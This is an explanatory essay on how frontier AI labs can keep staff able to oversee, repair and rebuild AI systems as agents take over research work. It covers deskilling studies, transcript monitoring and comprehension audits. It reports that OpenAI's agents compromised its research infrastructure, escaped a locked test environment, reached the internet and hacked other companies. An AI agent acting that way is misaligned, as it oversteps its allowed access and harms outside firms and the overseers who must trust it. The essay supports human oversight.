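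Testing for danger now includes watching the agents that work on a laboratory's own systems. One monitoring system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic: Claude Now Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026). People therefore read roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and they depend on software to choose the ones that most need human review.

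People still decide what to release. OpenAI says its staff decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. But these decisions depend on evidence that AI increasingly gathers and grades. Both companies use AI to judge how often their agents succeed.

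Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to summarize AI's role in the company's work in one index. The company sampled about 15,000 research and engineering tasks from July 2026, and Claude rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. ITHome reports that Claude led about 26% of the work, meaning that people mainly supervised, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and none was fully autonomous. According to OpenAI's figures, people still steer its work too, and over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

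Both companies gain if investors and customers believe their AI is very capable. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". But there is some outside evidence. METR, an independent AI evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, tentatively crediting AI with about 80% of the speedup (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

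None of these figures measures what the staff could still do without AI. People could lose that ability if experienced staff lose their skills, newcomers never gain them, or AI builds systems that no person has ever understood.

### Skills that fade

The most direct evidence of fading skills comes from endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after it arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. But the study wasn't randomized, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the research, points out that the patients or the season might explain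 some of the drop.

A newer trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the software, but most of that gain disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

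The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least for those six doctors, but they can't rule out a smaller one. Both studies may understate the risk at AI laboratories because the software only pointed at growths. The doctors still steered the camera and looked for themselves, while an engineer who hands a whole investigation to an agent may not look at all.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some feared a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but lose those skills by relying on it. Others did some tasks by hand to keep their skills sharp. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. It shows that some staff were worried, but it didn't measure how much skill anyone had lost.

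A program designed for retiring workers could help with this loss because some people still have the knowledge. An interviewer could use the critical decision method to ask engineers who ran training by hand in 2023 about their worst crashes. But the knowledge-loss risk score probably wouldn't lead a manager to start such a program, because half of it depends on how soon someone will leave, and these engineers may lose the skill while staying in the job.

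### Skills that newcomers never gain

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized experiment on how programmers learn. They gave 52 programmers, mostly junior, up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

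The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer who worked by hand did better than about 77% of those who had AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most to check an AI's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

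The result depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The researchers watched recordings of every session and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use, which Anthropic lists in its account of the study.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
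| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it doesn't show what anyone would remember months later. The study is good evidence that people can finish a task with AI and come away knowing less about it, but it doesn't prove that AI makes people slower or dumber. Many readers assumed it did, and the software developer Goedecke questioned that assumption in *How does AI impact skill formation?*

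Two other studies also link AI use to worse performance or slower improvement. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) included an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse at the end, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. But those who asked may have found the puzzles harder to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among people on the rosters of elite contests. The researchers think that contests that ban AI select people who use it to practice more and exclude those who use it to avoid practice.

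This evidence all concerns students and junior programmers, and there is much less about research staff. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. Companies' usage records show people applying skills they already have, and only controlled experiments, which are much smaller, show whether anyone is gaining new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already widely eroding learning.

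The laboratories' reports show that newcomers have less contact with experienced people. One Anthropic employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. That may be true of questions juniors know to ask, but a senior engineer who looks at a junior's screen may notice a mistake the junior would never have asked about. Collins's laser builders likewise often didn't know which details mattered until they had visited someone with a working laser.

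Retirement programs don't fix this, because they prepare a successor to take over an expert's job and rely on the job itself to build most of the skill afterward. Mitsubishi's trainees had 9 to 13 years of practice before their veterans began teaching them. A newcomer at an AI laboratory could watch every interview with a senior engineer and still never have found the cause of an easy crash, because Claude handles those.

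### Systems that nobody ever understood

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic can see that the errors dropped, but probably no one has studied all the fixes closely enough to explain them.

The quantity of code makes this hard to avoid. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a fair guide to how much code there is to read. Someone who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now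 reads every proposed change. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

Interviews cannot recover this kind of knowledge, because no expert ever had it. The closest earlier case is Fogbank, a material that depended on an impurity without its makers knowing. Y-12's engineers eventually found the impurity by experiment, and people at an AI laboratory could also use experiments to study a system that Claude built. But they would need the skill to run those experiments, so this loss would be worse if the other two had already happened.

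### Does the loss matter?

Some engineers at Anthropic think losing coding skills matters little, and they have a good case. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand. When newer languages took over that work, most programmers forgot how to do it, and they went on to write much larger programs. People who hand coding to AI can likewise spend their time deciding what to build and whether it is good enough. Skills also go out of date quickly. If AI can go from leading under 1% of a company's research work to leading 26% in six months, a newcomer could spend a year learning a job that no longer exists. One engineer pointed out that worrying about "getting rusty" assumes coding will someday go back to how it was, and doubted that it would. A model also doesn't retire, so a laboratory can store it, run thousands of copies, and ask it at any hour how a piece of code works, which nobody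 can do with a weapon designer who left in 1995.

The claim that people will move up to higher-level judgment describes the present division of work fairly well, but the people who now supply that judgment got it by doing the lower-level work. One senior engineer said they could recognize a correct answer because they had learned software engineering "the hard way", and that a beginner would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving. A security engineer needed experience to see that one of Claude's proposals was clever but dangerous. The claim also assumes that people will keep their judgment even if their lower-level skills fade, but the airline pilots Casner tested had kept their hand-flying skills and lost some of their mental ones. Claude is also getting better at picking the next research step, which suggests that people may not be the only ones supplying judgment for long.

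The comparison with memory management also has a weakness. Software that manages memory follows fixed rules that some specialists still understand, but an agent can solve the same problem differently from one day to the next.

Some old skills do become worthless within months. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because anyone can look up the syntax. This is less true of finding errors, though Claude is now very good at that too, as the training crash shows. An engineer may not need that skill on an ordinary day, but they need it when they can't trust the agents, as in July 2026, when OpenAI had to work out how to continue training after its own agents had compromised its systems.

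Even then, OpenAI's staff weren't left without AI. In August the company restricted its strongest model, Astra, to more secure systems. Use of Astra in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. A laboratory with several models can therefore use one to investigate another. This answers the worry about losing access to a single model, though less well if the older models have similar faults, because staff then have to judge the evidence themselves.

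Shen and Tamkin's study gives some support to the claim that AI can explain its own work. The programmers who asked for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But half of the 24 people in the table used the assistant in one of the three ways associated with low scores, even though they knew a quiz was coming. Engineers who face a deadline and no quiz have less reason to ask for explanations.

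Some explanations are easy to check. When Claude blamed a debugging option for the training crashes, an engineer could test that by switching the option on and off. An explanation of why a new model is safe is much harder to test. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That is useful, but the reviewer couldn't have explained the other two-thirds, because it would have missed them.

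People also disagree about evidence of danger after studying it closely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a separate assessment of the company's speedup, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. If a model had offered another interpretation, somebody would still have had to know enough to judge it.

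## What would keep people able to run AI development?

Of the skills that AI has taken over, a laboratory needs to keep only those its staff would need if they had to work without their best agents. That could happen if staff stopped trusting the agents, lost access to them, or had to stop developing new models for a while.

| Situation | What people would have to do | AI they could still use |
|---|---|---|
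| Untrustworthy agents | Cut off the agents' access, trace what they changed, and judge whether the newest models are safe | Older models, unless those have the same fault |
| Unavailable agents | Keep systems running or shut them down safely | Perhaps none, but probably for days rather than months |
| A pause in development | Secure the existing models and work out whether it is safe to go on | Existing models, as far as the rules allow |

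People would need the most skill to oversee agents they can't trust. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In such a case people have to work out what the agents did without relying on the agents' own accounts.

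A pause needs many skilled people, but they wouldn't have to train a model by hand. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to at least January. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

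### How many people would it take?

A small team can retrain an old model. Alex Paino, who led machine learning for the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, thought five to ten people could now rebuild the earlier GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. Arcee, an American company of 30 people, trained its Trinity Large model in 33 days for about $20 million, VentureBeat reported. Its leaders told the AI newsletter Interconnects that they had built a training team in six months.

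Neither case shows what people could do without AI. OpenAI's small team would reuse much of what a larger research program had produced, and Arcee's engineers could presumably use AI tools. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said a task becomes "immensely easier" once you know someone else has done it. But every country that built an atomic bomb after the United States knew it was possible, and all of them took longer.

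Selsam has since written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). So a team that could rebuild GPT-4 might still be unable to find a fault in the code its agents wrote last week.

A large laboratory might sensibly aim to have a few dozen people who can inspect, stop and repair its current systems, and who could train an older kind of model if they had to. Ten people might have enough skill between them, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that a company with very few researchers would leave dangerous decisions to a handful of people with few checks on them.

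### What is different about AI?

A Fogbank recipe from 1989 would still have been useful in 2000, but AI methods can go out of date between one model and the next. OpenAI couldn't train GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software setup as GPT-4, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. No single cluster of chips was big enough, so engineers had to spread the training over several.

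AI companies also keep their methods secret from one another, so a laboratory is unlikely to lend a rival the engineer who knows why its training runs fail. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, can share specialists with other plants and read in IAEA guides how competitors preserved their knowledge.

Staff take much of that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Many are young, and rivals compete hard for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, and that he asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This movement may preserve skill in AI as a whole, because people who leave one laboratory usually keep using what they know. But the laboratory they leave still has a gap that a plan based on retirement dates wouldn't predict.

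Finally, AI systems may exceed anyone's understanding. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes research in which people kept the authority to decide, but each decision rested on more agent work than one person could inspect closely. It warns that people may end up as reviewers who can only say "yes". Interviews and apprenticeships cannot pass on understanding that nobody has. People can still know what data went into a model, how they trained and tested it, and how to switch it off. If they also need to know why it behaves as it does, they will have to do research to find out, restrict the model, or not build it.

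### Which staff and skills come first?

An AI laboratory could adapt the IAEA's knowledge-loss risk score, which multiplies a rating for how hard someone is to replace by a rating for how soon they are expected to leave. The laboratory would swap the second rating for one based on how long it has been since the person did the job without AI. Suppose two engineers each rate 5 for difficulty of replacement because they have rare knowledge of failing training runs. One last diagnosed a failure by hand two years ago, rates 5 for lack of practice, and scores 25. The other did so last month, rates 1, and scores 5. The first engineer needs practice soon, even if they intend to stay for ten years.

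Rating 40 people four times a year, at 15 minutes each, would take 40 hours of managers' time. There is little evidence that ratings alone preserve skill, since the nuclear case studies mostly show that managers identified their experts. Ratings are useful mainly for deciding who should get the more expensive help.

Managers could easily preserve a skill that will be useless next year. They can reduce that risk by choosing which skills to preserve based on the emergencies a laboratory might face rather than its current job titles. Whatever training method is in use, somebody will have to know how AI agents get access to the chips and how to revoke it.

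### Interviews about failed training runs

The training of GPT-4.5 is a good subject for the critical decision method. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking AI experiments, rare bugs, including one in a routine for adding up numbers, caused errors that raised no alarm. Engineers had to work hard to find the bugs. An interviewer could ask an engineer who was there what first made them doubt the results, what else they suspected, and what a newcomer would have blamed.

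Training software normally logs each step, so the interviewer could check the engineer's memory against the record, which is often impossible with a surgeon or a fire commander. Four two-hour interviews would take 240 to 280 hours of an analyst's time at the rate Sullivan and colleagues estimated. A language model could reduce those hours by transcribing the interviews and drafting the timeline. The evidence for such interviews comes mostly from medical courses that included supervised practice, so a laboratory shouldn't expect much from the transcripts alone.

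Engineers may object that the laboratory has already discarded the software involved in the incident. For that reason, the interview is better spent on how the engineer told a software fault from bad data, or decided that a strange result was worth a week's work. That knowledge should stay useful for longer than the details of the software. The objection is also a good reason to hold the interview within weeks of the incident instead of waiting for the engineer to resign.

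### Records of why people decided

Sandia's engineers recorded why they accepted flawed parts because the explanation was a required field, and an AI laboratory could require the same for code changes. The laboratory has a full history of those changes, but it may not show why a person accepted each one. If 40 people each wrote explanations for ten minutes a week, 46 weeks a year, the work would take about 300 hours a year.

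An agent can fill in a required field with a fluent reason that the person accepting the result never considered. Before reading the agent's summary, that person should therefore write two or three sentences on why they accept the result and what would change their mind. A colleague can then pick a few of these decisions each month and ask the person about them face to face.

### Learning beside people and working without AI

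*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) argues that a junior researcher who lets AI plan experiments may never learn what makes evidence decisive. It doesn't measure the effect, but Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learned less when AI could write their code, which gives the argument some support. Working beside an experienced colleague would help newcomers notice things they wouldn't think to ask an AI about.

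Apprentices also need work to practice on. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) advises scientists to ask whether handing over a task would weaken expertise that the group wants to keep. A laboratory could reserve a few such tasks for people working without AI. The best ones at present are those AI does badly, because the company needs people to do them anyway. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). But such tasks will become rarer. The same paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

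A laboratory can also save the state of a failed run and have people find the fault again, much as airlines have pilots practice dangerous situations in a simulator. Instructors would know the fault, so they could grade each attempt. But these exercises would cover only faults that someone has already found, so people also need some real work.

The case for regular practice rests on the studies of surgeons and pilots, and nobody knows whether skill at debugging a training run fades at the same rate as theirs. A laboratory could find out by testing the same people on replayed faults after one, three and six months.

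Cost will be the main objection. A laboratory would pay expensive people to work slowly while its rivals used their best agents, and a newcomer it trained might leave for one of those rivals. The laboratory can limit the cost by having newcomers and veterans practice on the same days. But it can't recover what it spent on someone who leaves, which makes a common rule more attractive, because every laboratory would then train people the others might hire.

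### Keeping the chips and the tools

People who practice AI development need their own chips, just as Y-12's alloy makers needed a working furnace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $200 million pretraining GPT-4.5. A practice model at 1% of that cost would use about $2 million of computing.

People would also need tools that don't depend on agents. They would need a way to log in, read the code and stop a job by hand, as well as a clean stored copy of the software and older models that still run. Somebody has to use the manual controls regularly, because an agent may change the system in a way that breaks them without anyone noticing.

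Chips are too scarce to leave idle, as managers will point out. Unlike a furnace at Y-12, which had little other use, the chips reserved for practice can do ordinary work for 50 weeks a year, with the practice team entitled to take them back for the other two weeks or in an emergency.

### A team of 40

Suppose a team of 40 trains models for a laboratory, and its managers pick four jobs that people must be able to do without the newest agents. If those jobs have 26 places in total, some people could hold two.

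| Job | People in practice | Days a year each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault in a failing training run | 8 | 12 | 768 |
| Find out why a model behaves oddly | 6 | 12 | 576 |
| Shut out the agents and restore clean systems | 8 | 4 | 256 |
| Trace what went into a model | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| **Total** | **26 places** | | **1,728** |

Two experienced people would each spend another 12 days a year choosing the problems and reviewing the attempts, bringing the total to 1,920 hours. If everyone on the team works 1,800 hours a year, that is 2.7% of the team's time, or about six days a person. Interviews, written reasons and scoring would add roughly 630 hours and raise the share to about 3.5%. Even at $1 million a year per employee, the labor would cost about $1.4 million. The 12 practice days a year are a guess, and doubling them would raise the share to about 6%.

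Two of the jobs need eight people because of turnover. Covering a job around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires five people working 40 hours each. If each person has a 20% chance of leaving during the year and the laboratory keeps only six people practiced at the job, the chance that at least five remain at the end is about 66%. With eight, it is about 94%. The real odds are worse because colleagues sometimes leave together, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

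A replacement will also need time to learn. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving a team two months to relearn a departed colleague's work before the team can continue extending it. If only one person knew how to do a job, nobody would be able to cover it in the meantime.

All 26 could do their own jobs well while the team still couldn't take a model from raw data to release. Sims made the same point about weapons specialists who each know their own part. So a laboratory would also need to try building a model without AI.

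### Does anyone require it?

Laboratories, researchers and governments have made many proposals since the summer of 2026, mostly about how fast AI develops. None would require a laboratory to keep people able to do the work themselves.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", mainly asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter doesn't mention staffing, but a government that wanted to slow automated development would need people able to do some of the work more slowly.

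In a statement the New York State Assembly (2026) published that September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a shared framework for pacing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed giving companies incentives to move computing power and skilled staff to safer work once automated research passed a danger threshold. This plan depends on companies still having those staff when the threshold is passed.

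Amodei called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His November essay outlined legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses each one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. None of the principles is about staffing or how well people understand what they approve.

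Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after it finishes training, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. But even 90 days would give staff little practice working without AI, because they could keep using the previous model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That would give people more time to study a model before it works on its successor, but they would still be working with AI.

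The closest proposal is the comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October that they knew of no published regime for frontier AI that makes proof of human understanding a condition for continuing development. Under their proposal, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display the work but not to answer questions. If they fail the audit, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until they fix the problem.

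The auditors don't have to examine everything. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits catch at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues also studied the public code of 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on code with signs of AI use and to 46% on other code. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, spread over more code. Many people read code without commenting, so the figures are only indirect evidence of declining attention. The pattern may also differ in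 the laboratories' private code.

No laboratory has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues recognize that competitors might weaken them, and think the best protection would be outside rules that bind every laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so the auditors may soon be able to get in too. But the audits would test only whether people can explain their work, and someone who can explain a training run may still be unable to repair one.

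Nuclear regulators certify individual reactor operators, so there is a precedent for requiring both knowledge and skill. Bodkin and colleagues caution that engineers understand reactor theory much better than anyone understands a large AI model. An examiner could still test someone on handling a failing training run or a compromised agent, since neither requires a full explanation of why the model behaves as it does.
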